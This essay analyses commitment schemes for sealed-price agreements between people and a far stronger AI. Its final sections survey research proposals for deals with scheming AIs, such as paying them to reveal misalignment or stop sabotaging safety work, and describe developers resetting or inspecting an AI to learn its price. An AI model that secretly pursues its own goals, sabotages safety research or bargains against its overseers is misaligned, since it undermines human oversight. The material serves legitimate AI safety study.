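Quantum messages looked promising because measuring a particle generally disturbs it. In a scheme that Bennett and Brassard published in 1984, the sender encodes random bits in single particles, such as photons. The sender uses the same basis, or way of encoding, for every particle, choosing the rectilinear basis to commit to 0 and the diagonal basis to commit to 1. The receiver measures each particle in a randomly chosen basis. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the basis and the bits, and the receiver compares the bits with the measurements made in that basis.

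The receiver cannot tell which basis the sender used, because random bits produce exactly the same mixture of quantum states in either. Suppose the sender prepared the particles honestly but later names the other basis. The receiver measured about half the particles in that basis, and each of those results has a 1/2 chance of contradicting the bit the sender claims. Each particle therefore exposes the sender with probability 1/4, and the chance that none of 100 particles does so is about 3 in 10 trillion.

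But the sender can cheat by creating entangled pairs, sending one particle from each and keeping the other. At the opening, the sender measures the particles it kept in whichever basis it chooses, and the results match the receiver's every time. Bennett and Brassard described this attack themselves.

Mayers, in *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible*, and Lo and Chau, in *Is Quantum Bit Commitment Really Possible?*, extended the attack to quantum schemes in general. The argument for perfect hiding has four steps:

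1. The sender follows the procedure for 0 but postpones every private measurement and coin toss, keeping the possible outcomes in a quantum superposition. The receiver cannot detect this.
2. After the commit phase, the two parties share one joint quantum state. It would have been a different joint state if the sender had followed the procedure for 1.
3. Because the scheme hides perfectly, the receiver's part looks the same in both states. A theorem of quantum mechanics then guarantees that the sender can turn one joint state into the other by acting only on its own part.
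4. To open the commitment as 1, the sender performs this operation and continues honestly.

The operation plays the role of the second random string in the classical proof. If the scheme hides almost perfectly, the sender can reach a state very close to the one it needs, and the opening almost always passes.

*A short impossibility proof of quantum bit commitment* (Chiribella, D'Ariano and colleagues, 2013) recounts a long dispute over whether this argument covered every protocol. From 2000, critics proposed schemes with secret parameters, in which the right operation would exist but the sender might not know which it was. A more complete proof in 2007 ruled these schemes out, and the 2013 paper simplified it. The 2013 proof does not cover protocols that use trusted third parties or relativistic constraints. Mayers had claimed that the earlier proof also covered protocols based on relativity,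 but Kent's scheme evades it. That scheme requires a sequence of messages from the sender and guarantees that each is independent of the one before.

Quantum messages still offer a compromise. In a classical two-party scheme, one party can always cheat with certainty, and even a trusted public coin toss only lowers the worse of the two cheating scores to 3/4, where 1/2 would mean no successful cheating. Chailloux and Kerenidis prove that the best possible quantum limit is about 0.739.

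The number comes from balancing two attacks. Let t be the quantum version of the statistical distance between commitments to 0 and to 1. A receiver can guess the bit correctly with probability (1 + t)/2, and a sender can achieve an average success rate of at least (1 − (1 − 1/√2)t)². These two expressions both equal about 0.739 when t ≈ 0.4785.

Chailloux and Kerenidis also give a protocol that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. The parties jointly create a superposition in which the receiver's particle either carries the bit or carries no information. Giving more weight to the uninformative part protects the sender but also makes it easier for the sender to equivocate. The protocol therefore uses quantum coin flipping to prevent either party from shifting the weight much in its own favour. The limit also applies to repeated protocols, so repetition cannot lower the cheating probability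 below 0.739, and a probability that high would make the machine sale pointless.

### Limited storage and noisy channels

The attack on quantum commitments requires the sender to store particles undisturbed until the opening. Verbanis and colleagues note that quantum commitments can last arbitrarily long if a dishonest party's quantum storage is small and noisy enough. To defeat such a scheme, an AI would need better storage than that while the protocol is running. Building it afterwards wouldn't help, because the particles would be gone.

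Noise in an ordinary channel can also provide both guarantees. Suppose the channel flips one bit in ten at random. The sender transmits a random 10,000-bit codeword from an agreed set in which any two codewords differ in at least 500 positions. The sender also sends the price, masked with a universal hash of the codeword. If the set is large enough, the receiver cannot tell which of about 2^1,800 codewords the sender transmitted.

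To open the commitment, the sender reveals the codeword, which should differ from the received string in about 1,000 positions. Any other codeword would differ in at least about 1,400, because the sender does not know which bits the channel flipped. Sending a string halfway between two codewords doesn't work either, since each codeword would then differ from the received string in about 1,200 positions.

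An AI with better equipment could defeat the scheme. If only one bit in twenty arrived flipped at its receiver, the AI would be almost certain of the codeword. *On the (Im)possibility of Basing Oblivious Transfer and Bit Commitment* calls a channel "unfair" if honest parties know only a range for the noise while a cheater knows the actual level. A scheme must then work at every level in the range. *String commitment from unstructured noise* (2025) asks whether one general channel model could cover both noise and limits on storage.

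### Parameters with a hidden mode

A *dual-mode* commitment scheme can hide perfectly or bind perfectly, depending on its public parameters, and no efficient algorithm can tell which. For example, take four group elements g, h, u and v, and commit to m with

(u^m · g^r, v^m · h^r).

If u = g^s and v = h^s for the same s, the commitment is (g^(sm+r), h^(sm+r)). The random r masks m completely, so hiding is perfect. If the exponents of u and v differ, the two parts give independent equations that determine m and r, so binding is perfect.

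In the toy group, the parameters (2, 3, 16, 12) hide perfectly, because 16 = 2^4 and 12 = 3^4. Changing the last element to 13 = 3^5 makes them bind perfectly. For m = 6 and r = 2, the commitment under the hiding parameters is (16, 12), which has an opening to every price. Under the binding parameters it is (16, 8), which can be opened only to 6.

Damgård and Nielsen (2001), in *Perfect Hiding and Perfect Binding Universally Composable Commitment Schemes*, developed this idea to prove that commitments remain secure when many protocols run at once. Some steps in the proof need a commitment that can be opened to any value, while others need one whose value can be extracted. No key allows both, so they choose the kind of key separately for each commitment, and no efficient attacker can tell the difference.

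Dual-mode schemes therefore let designers postpone the choice between perfect hiding and perfect binding until someone generates the parameters, but the choice must still be made. An unbounded AI can compute the exponents and learn which mode was chosen. If the parameters are perfectly hiding and the AI is the sender, it can open its commitment to a different price, and if they are perfectly binding and the AI is the receiver, it can learn the committed price. The person dealing with the AI cannot tell from the parameters whether the scheme protects them.

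A less powerful AI that could break DDH but not compute discrete logarithms could still tell whether the parameters were binding or hiding. If they were binding, it could find the committed price by testing guesses, as with an ElGamal commitment. If they were hiding, it would need s to equivocate, and it would have to get s from whoever generated the parameters because it couldn't compute the discrete logarithm.

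## Which guarantee should be unconditional in an agreement with a far stronger AI?

In an agreement with a far stronger AI, the AI's commitments should be unconditionally binding and the person's should be unconditionally hiding. The impossibility theorem allows this because it applies to each commitment separately. The AI then can't use its computing power to change what it committed to or to learn what the person committed to, while the AI's own protection depends on the person's limited computing power. There are also good arguments for two simpler rules, making every commitment unconditionally hiding or making every commitment unconditionally binding, but each leaves the person exposed in some agreements.

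### Three possible rules

Timing and ease of repair both favour unconditional hiding. A strong AI adds another reason, because it might be able to read a computationally hidden commitment before it is opened, without leaving a trace. If it learned how low a seller would go, it could use this in every later negotiation with the same person. In the machine sale, unconditional hiding on both sides can be enough if the AI has to open first. It must then name its price before it learns anything about the person's, so being able to change its price gains it nothing.

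But sometimes the AI can't open first. Suppose it wants to prove its skill to a customer by forecasting next month's copper price, but without revealing the forecast early. It commits to the forecast and opens the commitment when the month is over. If it could equivocate, it could open the commitment to the actual price and appear to be right every month.

The argument for unconditional binding is that an agreement is supposed to hold the parties to their commitments. A court can rely on a perfectly binding commitment in thirty years without asking what anyone was able to compute in the meantime. Hiding may also be worth less than it seems, because a capable AI can use market data to estimate the person's floor, the lowest price they will accept. But an AI that relies on an estimate may lose the sale. If it thinks the floor is between 3 and 6 and seals a bid of 4, the bid may be too low.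 An AI that has read the floor doesn't take that risk.

The third rule makes the AI's commitments unconditionally binding and the person's unconditionally hiding. The AI can cheat only by changing its own committed values or by reading the person's before they are revealed, and the rule prevents both. The other two guarantees, hiding for the AI's commitments and binding for the person's, are computational and protect the AI from the person.

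The same division applies outside price negotiations. A commitment to an AI's forecast should be unconditionally binding, and a commitment to the questions on an exam the AI will take should be unconditionally hiding. To pick one of eleven records at random, an auditor can commit to a random number, let the AI announce another, and then reveal the first. The remainder when their sum is divided by 11 determines which record the auditor checks. If the auditor committed to 4 and the AI announced 9, the sum is 13 and the auditor checks record 2. The AI cannot steer the choice if the auditor's commitment is perfectly hiding.

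### The sealed-price sale

In the machine sale, the AI chooses g and h, and the person checks that they are valid. The sale then has three steps:

1. The person seals the floor m as a Pedersen commitment, C = g^m · h^r.
2. The AI seals its limit p as an ElGamal commitment, (g^s, g^p · h^s).
3. The person opens, and then the AI opens.

In the toy group, with g = 2 and h = 3, suppose the person's floor is 4 and the random number is 7. Modulo 23, 2^4 = 16 and 3^7 = 2, so the person sends their product, 32, which reduces to 9. The AI commits to its limit of 6 with the random number 3 and sends (8, 3). After both openings pass, the sale goes through at 5.

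Unlimited computing power doesn't help the AI here. The person's commitment, 9, has an opening for every price, such as (4, 7) and (6, 4), so the AI cannot tell which price the person chose. After the person reveals 4, the AI cannot change its own price to 4, because its commitment, (8, 3), opens only to 6.

More generally, the AI's price is fixed when it sends its commitment, and it is independent of the person's price. Let w stand for everything the AI knows before the sale, including its own random choices. Its message is some function of what it has seen, (A, B) = F(C, w), and F may be any function at all, however hard to compute. Every pair of group elements has exactly one ElGamal opening, so the message determines one price, D(A, B). The AI's price is therefore

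p = D(F(C, w)).

Because r is random and fresh, C is uniformly distributed whatever m is and whatever w is. The distribution of p is therefore the same for every floor:

Pr[p = v | w, m] = Pr[p = v | w, m′] for all prices v, m and m′.

The proof also covers an AI that tries to copy. Suppose it multiplies the person's 9 by 3, as in the copying attack on two Pedersen commitments, and uses the result, 4, as the second part of its own commitment. It still needs a first part, and only 2^8 = 3 would commit it to the person's price of 4. If it picks 4 instead, it commits to a price of 8. Each of the eleven possible first parts gives a different price, and the AI cannot tell from C which one matches the person's.

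At full size, the AI could seal a number that isn't a price, such as 5,000,000. That number would be just as fixed, and the person can treat it as a refusal to open.

The proof assumes that r is random and stays secret. If the person's computer draws r from only a few billion possibilities, the AI can try them all. If the AI supplied the app that generates r, it may already know r. The person can instead roll a die a hundred times, which gives enough randomness for a 256-bit r, but still needs a trustworthy machine to do the arithmetic.

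Independence doesn't stop the AI from guessing the person's floor well. Suppose it infers from market data that the floor, in thousands of euros, is 4 with 90% probability and 6 otherwise. Sealing its true limit of 6 would gain it 0.9 on average, while sealing 4 would gain it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. It will therefore seal 4, and the person will probably sell at 4. No commitment scheme can prevent this, because the AI would do the same if both sides used locked boxes.

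### Other ways to assign the schemes

The table shows the price at which the person sells to an AI that can compute discrete logarithms. It assumes that the AI seals its true limit of 6 unless it can find out the floor first.

| Person's scheme | AI's scheme | Price if the person opens first | Price if the AI opens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen | ElGamal | 5 | 5 |
| Pedersen | Pedersen | 4 | 5 |
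| ElGamal | ElGamal | 4 | 4 |
| ElGamal | Pedersen | 4 | 4 |

Only the first row protects the person in either order.

If both use the Pedersen scheme and the person opens first, the AI can open its commitment as 4. With shared parameters, it doesn't need to be strong, because it can derive its commitment from the person's. *Efficient Non-malleable Commitment Schemes* (Fischlin and Fischlin, 2009) describes the same problem in auctions, where a bidder turns a rival's sealed bid b into b + 1. In the toy group, an AI bidding against the person would double the person's commitment of 9 to get 18, which opens to 5 with the person's random number. *Efficient and Non-Interactive Non-Malleable Commitment* points out that the copier may be unable to open its commitment until it sees the first party's opening, so requiring the AI to open first also defeats the copying.

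Separate parameters, where each side commits under an h that the other chose, stop only a weak AI from copying. Someone who knew the trapdoor for the person's commitment could open it as 4, reset the AI, and open it again as 7. If the AI's price followed the person's both times, the AI's commitment would have two openings, which would reveal the discrete logarithm of the other h. A weak AI can't find this logarithm, but a strong one can compute it directly.

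If both use the ElGamal scheme, the AI reads the person's floor of 4 from their commitment and commits to 4 itself. It makes no difference who opens their commitment first, because the AI already knew the person's price when it chose its own.

### One-sided statistical security

Cryptographers call this protection *one-sided statistical security*. One party is safe from an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the other only from an opponent with limited computing power. The idea dates to at least 1987. In *Multiparty Computations Ensuring Privacy of Each Party's Input*, Chaum, Damgård and van de Graaf (1988) presented a protocol that lets several parties compute any agreed function of their secret inputs. To their knowledge, it was the first to let a participant with limited resources compute securely with one whose computing power may be unlimited.

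They divide the commitment schemes in the same way. The protected participant can use a discrete-logarithm scheme that hides each bit unconditionally. The others use a scheme that binds unconditionally. In that scheme, a commitment to a bit b is (−1)^b · r² modulo N, where N has two secret prime factors. With N = 77 and r = 5, a commitment to 0 is 25 and a commitment to 1 is −25, which equals 52 modulo 77. No square leaves remainder 52 when divided by 77, so nobody can open 52 as 0. But anyone who can factor N can read the bit.

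The parties write the function as a circuit of logic gates. Each participant in turn scrambles the truth table of every gate by shuffling its rows and flipping random columns and entries, commits to the flips, and proves by repeated coin-toss checks that they scrambled it honestly. The protected participant goes last, because the others must be able to re-randomise the commitments of everyone before them, and the discrete-logarithm scheme doesn't support this. The participants then announce their inputs in masked form and look up the matching rows. Even if all the others conspire, they see the protected input only under a random mask, in effect a one-time pad, that no amount of computing can remove.

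This would improve on the sealed-price sale, where both sides reveal their prices even if there is no deal. A circuit could compare the two prices and output only the midpoint or "no sale". If the prices don't meet, each side learns only that. If they do, each side can work out the other's price from the midpoint. For example, a person with a floor of 4 who hears "5" can work out that the AI's limit was 6. Chaum and colleagues note that no protocol can prevent a party from combining its own input with the output in this way.

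Only one party can have unconditional protection. Suppose A holds several secrets and will disclose exactly one to B, who wants to choose it without letting A know which. If A is protected unconditionally, her messages must contain enough information to determine one secret but no others. An unbounded A can then work out which one, so B's choice is not unconditionally protected. In 1987 this result was folklore without a formal proof.

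Later protocols need far fewer messages. Four are enough if only the unbounded party receives the result, and five if the bounded party receives it too, assuming DDH or one of two similar problems is hard. The unbounded party again commits to its input with a statistically binding scheme, and the bounded party with a statistically hiding one.

### What the AI risks

The division by role keeps the AI's price secret only while the person lacks the computing power to find it, and that may change. Suppose the person gets help from another AI that can compute discrete logarithms. The helper works out the 6 in the commitment (8, 3), and the person then opens their own commitment, 9, with price 6 and random number 4. The sale goes through at 6, and the AI pays 1,000 euros more than it should.

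A helper that could break DDH but not compute discrete logarithms would do less damage. It could read the 6, but the person's price would already be fixed, so the person could only abandon the sale and ask for 6 the next day. The AI can also make the helper's work harder by splitting its price between two unconditionally binding schemes that rely on different problems.

The rule gives no clear answer when nobody knows which side is stronger, for example when two companies' AIs bargain with each other. Protecting both sides against unlimited computing power requires outside help, either physical or from a third party. Without it, protecting one side always leaves the other exposed.

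Outsiders are also a risk. The person could forward (8, 3) to another seller whose AI can read it, and that seller would know to ask for 6. The AI can avoid this by using the Pedersen scheme and opening first. As the table shows, that also protects the person, but the AI must reveal its price while the person can still back out.

If the AI accepts that risk, it doesn't need a commitment at all. The person seals the floor, the AI announces its price openly, and the person opens the floor. The AI's price is still independent of the floor, and an open announcement is perfectly binding. The ElGamal commitment only lets the AI wait to reveal its price until the person has opened the floor. Unconditional binding is essential when the AI must fix a value and keep it secret for longer, as with the copper forecast.

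### Refusing to open

Whoever opens last can see the other price and then refuse to open. If the AI opens first, it has to decide whether to refuse before it knows the person's floor, which makes refusing much less useful. But the person can then refuse after seeing the AI's price of 6.

If the person commits with Pedersen and the AI with ElGamal, the person's price stays secret until the person opens, and the AI's price stays fixed, whichever party opens first. The party less trusted to finish should therefore open first. A deposit from the other party addresses the remaining risk that it will refuse to open after seeing the first price.

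Gentile's doctoral thesis on sealed-bid auctions uses hidden cryptocurrency payments to keep the deposit secret, so that it doesn't reveal the sealed bid. The deposit equals the bid plus the cost of running the protocol, so cheating is never profitable. But if the currency hides amounts in Pedersen commitments, an AI that can compute discrete logarithms could back its bid with coins that don't exist.

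Secure computation has the same difficulty, because someone usually learns the result first. In the five-message protocol, the unbounded party learns it one message before the other party and could stop there. Chaum and colleagues release the result one bit at a time, so nobody is ever more than one bit ahead. But if the result is a four-bit price, an AI that learns from a single bit that the price is at least 8 may already know enough to leave.

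### Terms that need no secrecy

Most terms of an agreement aren't secret from the other party. If the AI promises to deliver the payment by Friday, or the person promises to include the spare parts, they can publish the terms before witnesses. This binds them without a commitment scheme, because everyone has seen the same text. To change it, the AI would have to alter every independent copy and discredit the witnesses, which takes hacking or persuasion rather than computation.

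The parties should publish the full text, since a short digest is only computationally binding. They also shouldn't rely on ordinary digital signatures alone, because a sufficiently strong AI could forge the person's signature or disown its own. Having witnesses hear both parties agree avoids this weakness.

In the machine sale, this leaves only the two prices to seal. The parties can publish everything else beforehand, including the midpoint rule, the order of opening, the deadline and the penalty for not responding.

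### What makes a deal with an AI credible?

Recent proposals for deals with AI systems mostly address a different problem, whether anyone will keep the promise. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to take over. It suggests paying such an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. According to the paper, the main obstacle is that humans may struggle to make promises the AI believes.

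Its main remedy is for the AI company to donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money stays in escrow until people can judge, perhaps years later, whether the AI kept its side of the deal. A record of prompt payment in small deals and expensive preparations, such as endowments and legal arrangements, would add credibility. Broken promises and training AIs on invented facts would reduce it.

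An offer is worth less to an AI that doubts humans will keep it. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, describes a sincere offer of half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that humans follow through, and the AI halves that probability because it can't fully trust the evidence, the offer is worth only about an eighth of all future resources to the AI. Finnveden is more hopeful about promises of small favours, because actually arranging one may be easier than faking convincing emails and videos of people arranging it.

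Several proposals are meant to make human statements more believable. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden suggests that a company choose a string of text and never lie to its AIs when that string is present. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns this into detailed rules. Only designated staff could use the string, the company would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a quarterly report.

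*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* proposes using legal contracts, but notes that a company can't contract with an AI directly because the AI isn't a legal person. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors payments that the AI can verify soon and humans can't take back. Money in a bank account doesn't fully meet the second condition, because humans could seize it before the AI spends it.

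A commitment scheme can show that the company didn't change a sealed offer, but it can't make the company pay or show that the offer was ever real. A developer that controls everything an AI sees could stage a fake deal with valid commitments. The AI also needs trustworthy tools to check an opening. Finnveden raises this problem about digital keys. He knows of no scheme that a language model could verify within its own forward pass (the single run through its network that produces each piece of text), so it would have to rely on external tools. A model would also need external tools to check a full-size Pedersen commitment.

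The scheme also doesn't determine whether the AI will keep its side of the agreement. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people shouldn't let an AI become superintelligent in exchange for a share of the future, because it probably won't value keeping promises for their own sake. *Honorable AI* proposes finding a human-level AI that would keep its word even in extreme situations, and only then letting it grow stronger. They disagree about the AI's character, and unconditional binding can't make up for an AI that doesn't keep its word.

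Each side has a reason to hide how much it would accept, and sealed values could help with this narrower problem. Redwood Research observes that an AI may refuse to start negotiating until it is confident that humans won't exploit what they learn. *Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box", in which a trusted delegate for each side bargains in a secure environment and both delegates' memories are then wiped. If the deal is set by a simple rule, such as the midpoint between the two sides' limits, secure computation could replace the delegates. But an AI may reveal that it is misaligned just by having a price. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore suggests instructing even aligned AIs to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that taking part reveals nothing.

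These proposals are mainly about payment, honesty and verification, and they discuss credibility without comparing unconditional hiding with unconditional binding. The argument for dividing the guarantees by role therefore rests only on cryptography. It also assumes that the AI runs outside the person's control, which is often false in the deals discussed.

A developer that can inspect an AI's memory can read its random number s, so no commitment scheme can hide the AI's price from that developer. The developer can also learn the price without reading the memory, by resetting the AI. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that humans can wipe the AI's memory and run the experiment again. In a sealed-price sale, the developer could seal 4, let the AI open its 6, reset the AI to its state before the sale and then seal 6. The AI would seal 6 again and pay 6. The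 AI would be the weaker party in that sale regardless of its computing power, and only hardware that the developer couldn't inspect or reset would protect it.
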